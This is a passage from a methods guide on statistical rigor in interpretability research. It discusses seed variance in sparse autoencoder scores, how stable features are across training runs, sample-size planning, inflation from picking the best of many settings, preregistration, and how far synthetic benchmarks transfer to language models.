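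A difference that passes this threshold shows that one trained SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better, because training the same design again produces a different SAE.

Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three training seeds each. The variants differed in a single setting, as in many comparisons developers make. On nine of the 34 scores he examined, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. These nine included SCR and TPP at their usual setting of *N* = 10, sparse probing with one latent, and the newer version of sparse probing with 16 latents. On these scores, a developer who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed.

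This count illustrates noise but isn't strong evidence of it, as Chanin points out. If every winner were random, the three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores. All three seeds agreed on nine scores, compared with about two expected by chance, so some scores do carry information about the variants. But agreement between seeds doesn't make a score valid. The same variant won on TPP at *N* = 500 with every seed, although that score gets worse as training continues.

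In Chanin's breakdown of the variation in sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 5% and the training seed for 71%, with the rest coming from changes during training. The variant's share was clearly larger than noise would produce for only seven of the 34 scores, four of which measured basic properties such as reconstruction. With three seeds, the shares are imprecise. Designs that differ more would be easier to distinguish.

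Evaluating the same SAE repeatedly can't remove the noise from training. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 between training runs and 0.01 between evaluations of one SAE. A team that trains one SAE per design and evaluates each ten times can expect an error of about 0.029 in the difference between designs. If it trains five per design and evaluates each twice, the error falls to about 0.013 with the same number of evaluations. But the extra SAEs take time to train. Each of Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours on an H100, compared with 20 to 40 minutes for a typical evaluation.

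### Whether retraining finds the same features

Two SAEs can get the same score with different features, which matters when someone identifies a single latent as the model's feature for uncertainty. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the choice of seed after trying two seeds.

Later work found much less agreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs for Pythia,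 about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear explanations, so a latent that is easy to describe may be missing from an SAE trained from a different seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

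Feature stability also depends on the SAE's design. For their main results, both studies used TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested an older design that penalises activity instead, and found that 81% of its features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it reconstructed activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

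The unstable features are not simply noise, because their directions lay in much the same region from seed to seed. That region had fewer dimensions than the one containing the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. In such a case, a researcher can claim to have found the region but not the individual features.

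Unlike automated interpretation, feature stability across seeds has distinguished a trained model from a randomly initialised one. The share of stable features fell sharply in SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2. But a stable feature can still be wrong, because every seed may learn the same mixture of two correlated features.

Similar scores are even weaker evidence that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learned the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored close to one trained on 500 million on reconstruction and several other measures. But in one SAE design, only 29% of the features learned from 50 million tokens matched those learned from 500 million, and only 2% matched when the SAE was trained on 5 million.

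The number of training runs needed depends on whether the claim is about an average across features or about one feature. Two SAEs are enough for a useful estimate of the overall share of features that reappear in that setting, but they provide only one observation of whether a particular latent reappears. If a latent reappears in all of five further SAEs, its true reappearance rate could still be as low as 55%, by the same reasoning as for the 20 unrelated questions. To show that the rate is at least 95%, the latent would have to reappear in all of 59 further SAEs.

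### Planning the sample

A team should base its sample size on the smallest difference that would change its conclusion. A rise from 50% to 55% may be worthless if the team wants to use steering to control a model, but it could be interesting if the team only wants to know whether a direction is related to uncertainty.

The sample should then be large enough to detect a difference of that size most of the time. With the usual targets, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the team needs about this many independent items to distinguish a true rate from 50%:

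| True rate | Independent items | Items needed with 10 per template and a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | about 260 |
| 60% | 194 | about 1,070 |
| 55% | 783 | about 4,300 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times the sample. The original study, with an effective sample of 18, had about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a true rate of 60%.

To detect 60%, the team could write 194 templates and use each once, or write 107 and use each ten times. The better choice depends on whether writing templates or running the model takes more resources. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess until the team runs a small pilot study.

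These figures assume that the 50% baseline is known. Distinguishing a method that scores 50% from one that scores 60% takes about 390 independent items per method if each is tested on a separate set. Testing both on the same items usually takes fewer, because items that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and comparing the methods item by item cancels out that shared difficulty.

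A rough rule is to train each design 16(*s*/*d*)² times, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the smallest difference that matters. If *d* equals *s*, the rule gives 16 runs per design. If *d* is twice *s*, it gives four, but five or six is safer because the team has to estimate *s* from the same few runs. With three runs per design, a team can reliably detect only differences of about three standard deviations or more.

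### When only a few models are affordable

Few teams have the resources to test a large random sample of language models. If an effect appears in all three models that a team tests, it could still be missing from up to 63% of the rest, at 95% confidence, even if the team drew the three at random from all language models. Finding the effect in five models out of five would lower that limit to 45%. Real samples are usually less representative than random ones, because teams pick models that are easy to obtain, and models from one developer often share training data and design choices.

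The simplest response is to name the models in the claim and report each one's results separately. An average over three models hides whether the effect was similar in all of them or large in one and absent in the others. A single well-tested exception refutes a claim that every model has some mechanism, so a team that can test one more model should pick one in which the claim seems likely to fail.

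A team can also do most of its runs on a small model, where they take less compute. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and two on Llama 3 8B. They used the nine to measure how the number of unmatched latents changes as seeds are added, and the two to check that seeds also disagree on a larger model. The amount of disagreement differed between the models, so the variation between seeds on a small model can't be used as an error bar for a large one.

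Repeated runs are most valuable when the expected difference is small. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, but trained another set of SAEs, whose designs differed more, only once each because a run took about 12 hours. He argues that a single run is broadly sufficient when the differences are that large. That is reasonable for an obvious gap, but a single run can't show how much the gap would change with another seed, so a team that trains most designs once should still repeat at least one.

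## Handling settings chosen by exploration

The sample sizes above apply to a team that tests a single setting, but the hypothetical team tried 50 combinations of layer and steering strength and reported the best one. Every interpretability study involves choices like these, and researchers can rarely determine the right option from theory.

| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any layer of the network, or several together |
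| Threshold | How large an effect a component needs to count as part of a circuit |
| Number of components kept | From a few connections to a large share of the network |
| Sparsity | How many directions an SAE may use for each activation |
| Steering strength | What multiple of the direction to add |
| Kind of ablation | Overwriting a value with zero, an average, noise or the value from another prompt |
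| Prompt wording | Which templates, names and examples to use |
| Score | Accuracy, the probability of the right answer, or the distance between two sets of probabilities |

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution by overwriting its value. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) break the design of an ablation experiment into six choices. The options they list give 384 combinations, although some make little sense. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

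### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

An analysis is *exploratory* if the researchers chose its settings after looking at the results, and *confirmatory* if they fixed the settings beforehand. The same code can produce the same number either way, so readers can't tell which kind of analysis it was unless the researchers say.

Exploring different settings is legitimate and usually necessary. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a model represents a speaker's uncertainty, and a team that tested only one layer would probably choose a poor one. But reporting the best score as if the team had tried nothing else is a mistake.

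*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that discovery and testing need different study designs, and that researchers can't confirm an exploratory finding just by exploring again. If a second team sweeps the same 50 settings on new items and also reports its best score, it will probably get a similar number even if steering does nothing.

### How much selection inflates a score

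If a team runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each test has a 95% chance of giving a *p*-value above 0.05. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The same reasoning applies to the score of 61. Suppose none of the 50 settings works, so that each has a true rate of 50%, and suppose for now that the settings and the 100 items are all independent. Each score then has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting should score about

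50 + 2.25 × 5 = 61.

A setting chosen in advance would reach 61 by luck only 1.8% of the time, but the best of 50 settings would do so 59% of the time. The best of 50 would have to reach 66 for the probability of scoring that high by luck to fall below 5%.

Picking the best-scoring setting also exaggerates real effects. If every setting had a true rate of 55%, the highest observed rate would be about 66%, and a reader would think steering works much better than it does.

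Real settings aren't independent. Steering at adjacent layers usually gives similar answers, so 50 settings provide fewer than 50 separate chances to score high by luck. If the scores of every pair of settings have correlation *r*, the expected lead of the best setting is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). Clustered items increase the lead by making each score noisier. With the design effect of 5.5 from the previous section, the standard deviation of each score rises from 5 to about 11.7.

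| Items | Settings | Expected best of 50 when nothing works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 61 |
| Independent | Correlation of 0.8 | 55 |
| Ten templates | Independent | 76 |
| Ten templates | Correlation of 0.8 | 62 |

The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, but the team doesn't need to know the true value. As in the test against random networks, the team can repeat the whole sweep on the same items with many random directions and keep the best score for each direction. If many of these scores reach 61, selecting the best setting is enough to explain the team's result.

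### Evidence that choices change findings

How the settings were chosen matters more when reasonable settings lead to different conclusions. Studies of circuits have found that the settings can change both the score and the circuit.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested activation patching, a version of the interchange intervention that researchers use to locate important components. The researcher corrupts a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores one component's original value. If the model answers "Paris" again, that component matters for the answer.

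The corrupted prompt can replace the landmark with random noise or with another landmark, such as the Colosseum. With noise, the results had a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, which pointed to those layers as the place where the model recalls facts. With another landmark, the peak almost disappeared. The two methods also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 Small on sentences about who gave what to whom.

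Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches in normal use, so they recommend swapping the landmark instead. But they don't claim the results with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

Miller and colleagues studied *faithfulness*, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the model. The best-known circuit, which handles the same giver-and-recipient sentences, originally scored 87%. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

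Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and by 1 point on another, while the circuit does so by 2 points on both. Averaging across prompts first, then dividing the circuit's margin by the model's, gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

Some of these choices belong in the claim itself. A claim about a circuit, for example, is incomplete unless it names the type of ablation, because that can change which connections count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled transformer that computes the fraction of preceding characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. This connection is part of the circuit if ablation means overwriting it with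 zero, which destroys the information, but not if ablation means overwriting it with its value from another prompt, which changes nothing. Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network and one other, but they recovered both circuits perfectly once the correct circuits were defined using the same type of ablation as the search.

Méloux and colleagues, whose resampling results appeared in the previous section, also varied the method while keeping the data fixed. They ran seven configurations of a circuit search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the search estimated each connection's effect, how it combined effects across prompts and which replacement value it used. They compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven.

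On Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year, the typical circuit had 28 connections. Another configuration found a circuit with 10, and the two shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Their error rates were almost the same, at 19% and 20%, so the usual measure of success gave no reason to prefer either. On the giver-and-recipient task, the lowest overlap was a single shared connection. This is weaker evidence because all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect failed searches to find the same connections. On a third task, matching verbs to subjects, the overlap never fell below 0.53.

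They also varied the amount of noise in the corrupted prompts for GPT-2 Small from 0.01 to 5, and the circuit changed with it. They recommend reporting how sensitive a circuit is to such choices and disclosing when a mechanism appears under only one set of choices.

Two circuits can perform the same task through different connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of the performance. Low overlap is therefore strong evidence against calling one list of connections *the* circuit, but weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms. Makou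 and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most repeated searches.

Their scores also depended on which connections were kept. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only those the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The kind of ablation can also determine which circuit scores higher in a comparison. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, built circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of known ones, then checked whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also reproduced the model's behaviour better on new prompts. On Greater-Than, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the zero-ablation pairs where it did worse, the average gap was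 25.5 percentage points.

The behaviour test itself used values from other prompts, which gave ablation with such values an advantage. The experiment clearly shows that the choice of ablation can reverse a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that ablating with zeros gives the wrong answer. One response is to report results for several kinds of ablation, as *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, does.

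### Separate data and a written rule

The most important remedy is to choose settings on one set of data and test them on another. Geng and colleagues ran their search methods on one set of prompts, calculated faithfulness on 100 others, and measured behaviour on 100 more. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a circuit-finding competition, likewise compared its variants on data reserved for validation.

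The hypothetical team's testable claim already requires new templates. If both sets used the same templates, a setting that happened to suit one template would do well on both sets.

When researchers choose settings on the test data, readers need to know which method benefits. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) compared a new way of reading digits from a model's activations with a standard probe, and reported picking the probe's best result on the test set. This favours the standard probe, so it can't explain why the new method did better.

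The next remedy is to write down the rule for choosing a setting before looking at the scores. For example, the rule could be: "Use the layer and strength with the highest score on the old items. Exclude any setting that changes more than 5% of the answers to unrelated questions. If two settings tie, use the weaker one." Somebody else could apply this rule and get the same setting. Without a written rule, a team can switch layers because the highest-scoring one looks odd, or drop a template because it "didn't work", and barely notice that it has made another choice.

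A team should report the rule along with what it tried first, since it might have chosen the prompt in its plan because that prompt had already produced the expected pattern. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers disclose how many prompt versions they explored and which models they used during development.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A team also needs to decide what score will count as success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights that had learned to track nested brackets. McCann tested an explanation of one trained network against that network, and then against four others trained from different seeds. The first row uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

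| What the explanation has to match | Threshold | Same network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, failed | Three passed, one failed |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0, passed | 0.26 to 0.30, all failed |
| Effect of overwriting a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, passed | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
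| Loss after removing a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, passed | Same measurement as the row above |

The fixed thresholds kept the failures visible. McCann could otherwise have called 0.000174 close enough, or described a correlation of 0.69 as substantial agreement.

McCann acknowledges that the three passes on the same network are worthless as evidence. The explanation was the trained network itself, with its weights reorganised and labelled, so its weights had to match. The correlations passed because McCann changed the analysis. McCann had planned to predict each component's effect with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate. Across five seeds, those predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical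 errors. The correlations rose above 0.999 without any new evidence about the mechanism.

McCann explains these changes openly but lists only one deviation from the original plan, a different form of regularisation (a penalty on the weights during training). The original penalty would have made the first threshold impossible to meet. By the paper's description, the new prediction method and the use of trained weights in place of a compiled program were also deviations.

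Before fixing a threshold, researchers should check that a wrong explanation would fail to meet it. McCann did this for the output probabilities by damaging part of the network, which made the KL divergence almost 1,000 times larger. No such check could have made the two correlations on the same network informative, because a prediction that always equals the measurement will pass whatever the mechanism is.

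A study also needs a basis for its threshold. Merin tested whether a model computes an intermediate value, such as the sum of two numbers, on the way to its answer. The first version of the test missed a value that the model was certainly computing. Merin explored why, designed a second version, and ran it on 420 simulated datasets that lacked such a value. The highest reading was 0.19, so Merin set the threshold at 1.5 times that, rounded up to 0.30. The second version then found the value in two fresh cases and gave no false alarms on 420 fresh simulations.

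One of the planned cases was unusable because the model solved only 78% of the problems and the plan required 80%. Merin reports choosing a replacement model after seeing this result. The test was already fixed, so the substitution is only a small reason for caution.

Plans need a category for experiments that went wrong, with conditions set in advance, because researchers could otherwise use it to dismiss unwelcome results. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how small language models learn and then lose grammatical rules. They recorded their predictions before reading the data and marked each one as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction was unscoreable if, for example, an edit to the training data had also damaged unrelated abilities. They reported a prediction that missed its threshold by 0.008 as a failure.

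A mistake in following the plan doesn't necessarily ruin a study. The plan for *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) included a correction for multiple tests, but the analysis code left it out. Applying the correction later changed none of the verdicts, and the paper reported the omission.

### Showing the whole sweep

A team should publish every score from its sweep. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found with one version of a task on the other versions. It prints every score it measured at one circuit size, marks the pairs it didn't measure, and releases the scores for all ten sizes. The full tables showed that one search method sometimes produced weak circuits, which the summary curves had hidden.

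The shape of a sweep can be informative. Here are two invented sets of scores for the team's best layer:

| Steering strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated peak | 49 | 51 | 61 | 48 | 50 |
| Broad peak | 52 | 57 | 61 | 60 | 56 |

An isolated peak looks like luck, since a real steering effect probably wouldn't vanish after a small change in strength. A broad peak is better evidence of a real effect but doesn't rule out luck, because all five scores come from the same items and neighbouring strengths tend to give the same answers. A lucky set of items can therefore raise several scores together.

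Full sweeps also show readers when a score's meaning depends on a setting. SCR, for example, ranked better SAEs higher at one setting and lower at others, a reversal that testing only one setting would have missed.

### A fresh run at the chosen setting

The last step is to run the chosen setting once on new data. Suppose the team writes 194 new templates, uses each once, and gets the predicted answer on 104 of them, or 54%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 60%. This result is compatible with no effect and makes a large effect unlikely. The team should report both this result and the one from the sweep, and say which is which.

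If the team responds to a disappointing result by adjusting the strength and trying the same 194 items again, those items become part of the exploration, and the next test needs another new set. A fresh test of a claim about a training method also requires training again with new seeds.

A team that can't collect new data should at least compare its best score with the best scores from random sweeps. This comparison accounts for the number of settings the team recorded, but not for prompts it rewrote or analyses it abandoned.

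### Does a fixed plan stifle discovery?

A plan still lets researchers follow up an odd result halfway through a study, which is useful because odd results are often the most interesting ones. It only separates these extra analyses from the tests that the researchers promised in advance. Merin's second test came from an unplanned investigation of why the first had failed, and the paper labels that investigation exploratory. Li and Sreedhar include analyses they thought of later but don't give a verdict on them.

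Fixing a plan in advance can also make surprising results more believable. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted how a geometric property of a Gemma language model's activations would relate to its active SAE features, and found the reverse. Because the researchers fixed the analysis and the decision rule before anyone inspected the measurements, it is much less plausible that they kept adjusting the analysis until something striking appeared.

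Labeling exploratory work as exploratory can make a paper harder to publish. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that most experiments in the field are exploratory, although people treat them as confirmatory. It calls for more of both exploratory and confirmatory work, but notes that researchers have little incentive to present work as exploratory because major conferences rarely reward it. Reviewers would have to accept exploratory papers as sources of hypotheses for others to test.

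The hypothetical team could already describe its first study accurately: "In an exploratory sweep of 50 settings, the best one produced the predicted answer on 61 of 100 items, about what we would expect if none of them worked."

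## Arguing from the small study to a large model

Even a confirmed result applies only to the kind of case that the researchers tested. To draw a conclusion about a large language model from a synthetic dataset or a toy network, a team needs a reason to think the two are alike in the respect that matters. There are four kinds of reason:

- *Known phenomena reappear.* The small case shows effects that people have already seen in large models.
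- *Rankings agree.* Methods that do better on the small case also do better on large models.
- *The result survives changes to the generator.* It then doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of settings.
- *A prediction comes true.* The small case implies something that nobody has yet checked in a larger model, and a check confirms it.

A successful prediction is the strongest of these, because researchers can't have adjusted the small case to produce an answer that they didn't know.

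### Saliency methods on simulated pictures

An early example shows how much a verdict can depend on what researchers plant in the data. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) generated small pictures that could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, placed at random on a black background. They chose the labels so that a network had to follow a particular rule, and checked that the network gave the right answer for every combination of objects.

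Two of the rules were simple and depended on one object, such as "yes if the large box is present". Five were complex, such as "if the large box is present, answer according to the small box; otherwise, answer according to the letter". A saliency method succeeded on a combination of objects if it gave more than half its credit to the objects the rule used.

Most methods succeeded on average on the simple rules, in line with earlier evaluations, but most averages fell below half on the complex rules. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination of objects for any complex rule. Earlier controlled tests had used only simple planted rules, so their favourable results gave little evidence about networks that combine several parts of a picture.

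Kim and colleagues then made the test more realistic. Scores again dropped from simple to complex rules, both with two standard image networks and with pictures that had baseball stadiums in the background. But scores on the stadium pictures were lower, and every method's worst score was far below half even on the simple rules. The researchers therefore treat scores on the simulated pictures as a rough upper limit for scores on real ones.

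### Two synthetic tests with different winners

Two 2026 studies planted features in synthetic activations and reached different conclusions about which SAE design is best.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature fired independently of the others, and about 20 were active in each sample. The SAEs had the right settings for this data, with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active latents. The study compared four designs:

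- *TopK* keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents for every sample.
- *BatchTopK* keeps an average of 20 across a batch, so some samples can use more than others.
- *JumpReLU* learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- *Matryoshka* trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the first latents to learn general concepts.

When every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The other three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

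In a second version, the firing rates ranged from about three in a million to 6.3%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance.

The unequal rates help explain how an SAE can miss more than 90% of the features and still reconstruct fairly well. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature appearances, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The rarest half account for less than 1%. The SAEs recovered mostly the most common features, so TopK probably found nearly all the features that affect a typical sample. A count of recovered features gives the same weight to a feature that appears in one sample in 16 as to one that appears in three samples in a million.

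Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the larger SynthSAEBench generator, which adds a hierarchy and correlations. Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes.

| | *Sanity Checks* | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Active at once | About 20 | About 34 |
| Dependence between features | None | Hierarchy and weak correlations |
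| Firing rates | All 0.625%, or 0.0003% to 6.3% | 0.05% to 40% |
| SAE directions | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Main scores | Share of planted features with a close SAE direction | Match between paired directions; F1 |
| Best design | TopK | Matryoshka |

### What could explain the difference

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because SynthSAEBench didn't test plain TopK. They conflict over Matryoshka, which beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU in one study but not in the other.

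The generator is an obvious possible cause, because Matryoshka SAEs are meant to separate general concepts from specific ones, and independent features don't have that structure. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last there. In the table below, "match" is an average of the highest cosines between planted and learned directions.

| Design | Variance explained, 20 active | Match, 20 active | Variance explained, 100 active | Match, 100 active |
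|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The generator alone therefore can't explain why Matryoshka won in one study and not in the other.

A difference in training is another possible cause. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own synthetic test, so they presumably trained Matryoshka without the improved objective that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used.

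The effect of the SAE's width may depend on the choice of score. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 directions learns 4,096 of the 16,384 planted features perfectly. Averaging the best cosine over the SAE's directions gives a score of 1, but averaging it over all the planted features gives about 0.35, because the other 12,288 features have no close match.

Now suppose each of the 4,096 directions is an equal mixture of four features. The cosine between a mixture and each of its parts is about 0.5, so this SAE scores about 0.5 on both averages. The SAE with pure features scores higher than this one on the first average but lower on the second.

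Korznikov and colleagues don't say how wide their SAEs were on SynthSAEBench or which of these averages they took. An SAE with 4,096 directions could not reach TopK's match of 0.83 under the second average. So either their SAEs were wider than the ones Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained, or they averaged over the SAE's directions.

F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. In the test with equal firing rates, an SAE could learn every direction and still have a low F1. Its encoder measures how far an activation extends along each direction. A feature that is present adds about 1 to its own reading, while the other active features add random interference with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. With 3,180 absent features, many of their readings will be high by chance. By a rough calculation, the 20 highest readings would include only about seven of the 20 features that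 are present, for an F1 of about 0.35.

On SynthSAEBench, the comparable interference is about √34/√768, or 0.21 of a feature's strength. The supervised probes show that a simple classifier can detect the features there. TopK's 99.9% therefore measures how well it learns directions in data where features are very hard to detect. It doesn't predict a high F1 on that data or any other.

A direct comparison would train all six designs on both generators, with a narrow and a wide SAE and five seeds each, for a total of 120 SAEs. SynthSAEBench's standard SAEs take 15 to 20 minutes each, so the full set would take 30 to 40 hours on one H100, plus extra time for the wide ones. The researchers could then compute every score for every SAE and see which change reverses the ranking.

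Even that experiment wouldn't show which design recovers the most features from a language model. Korznikov and colleagues looked for TopK's advantage in Gemma-2-2B by comparing a fully trained TopK SAE with their frozen baselines. The baselines came about as close to full training as they had for other designs, and the researchers concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. They argue in the same paper that these scores can't establish that an SAE has learned a model's features, and for the same reason the scores can't establish that TopK failed to learn them. TopK's advantage may have disappeared on Gemma, or the scores may have been unable to detect it.

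### How much known phenomena prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their benchmark by listing five phenomena that researchers had already observed with SAEs on language models and that reappear on the synthetic data:

1. Matryoshka SAEs have good latents although they reconstruct activations poorly.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstruct well but have poor latents.
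3. SAE latents are worse at detecting features than supervised probes.
4. Allowing more active latents raises recall (the share of true cases detected) and lowers precision (the share of detections that are correct).
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

SynthSAEBench concludes that performance on its benchmark transfers to SAEs on real language models. The listed phenomena are weaker support for that conclusion if an unrealistic generator would also have produced them.

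Suppose there is a 30% chance that the synthetic data resemble a language model in the relevant respects. If realistic data would show some phenomenon 95% of the time and unrealistic data 90% of the time, observing it raises that probability only to 31%. If the figures are instead 80% and 30%, observing it raises the probability to 53%.

The trade-off between recall and precision belongs in the first group. When latents fire more often, they usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms, whatever the data. Probes trained on the correct labels should also beat a method without labels on most datasets. The near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is hard to interpret because the researchers had adjusted JumpReLU's settings to do well on the synthetic data.

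The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more informative, because good reconstruction could easily have gone with good latents. But the Matryoshka result depends on more than the generator. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka had both the worst reconstruction and the worst match. The real-model finding that the Matryoshka result is supposed to reproduce comes from SAEBench, and Chanin's later audit found serious faults in two of SAEBench's measures.

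A benchmark that reproduces known facts is a better guide to new findings that depend on the same properties. SynthSAEBench's main new finding is about Matching Pursuit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Feature directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, and most designs explained less of the variance there. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its latents became worse. The researchers infer that it uses accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

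This finding fits the known result that Matching Pursuit reconstructs language-model activations well but has poor latents. That result doesn't show that overlap is the cause, because something else in language models could produce the same pattern. The researchers recommend using the benchmark to develop and diagnose designs quickly, then testing promising ones on language models.

### Changing the generator

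A result that holds under one set of synthetic settings may depend on a setting that nobody can justify. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who accept that they don't know the right values for a language model, varied several properties of the data:

- the strength of the random correlations, from none to two and a half times the standard setting
- the number of underlying patterns that produce those correlations, from 1 to 100
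- how often features fire
- how much a feature's strength varies from sample to sample
- the shape of the hierarchy, with a version that had six levels instead of three

The number of correlation patterns made almost no difference. In most of the other variants, Matryoshka still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. The main exception was that the oldest design, which simply penalises activity, matched the planted directions best when feature strengths varied greatly. The researchers don't know why.

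That exception matters to anyone applying the ranking, because Matryoshka's lead may not hold in a language model whose feature strengths vary that much. A team could check how widely the activity of its own SAE's latents varies, but this is only a rough guide because the latents may not correspond to the model's features.

All the variants treat features as straight directions and an activation as their sum, and every SAE had 4,096 directions. The researchers consider it possible that a language model represents some concepts as curves or other shapes, and none of these tests covers that case. Agreement between ten versions of one generator is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two generators that rest on different assumptions.

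### Comparing a benchmark with ordinary networks

Researchers can also check directly whether an interpretability method behaves the same way on constructed networks and on ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues did this for InterpBench, whose small transformers learn to follow a chosen circuit. For each of 11 randomly selected tasks, they compared the compiled network, the InterpBench network and one they trained in the ordinary way.

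InterpBench ran the circuit-finding method ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, it substituted average values for the components ACDC had rejected, then measured the network's accuracy. The ordinary networks' results correlated more closely with those of the InterpBench networks than with those of the compiled networks.

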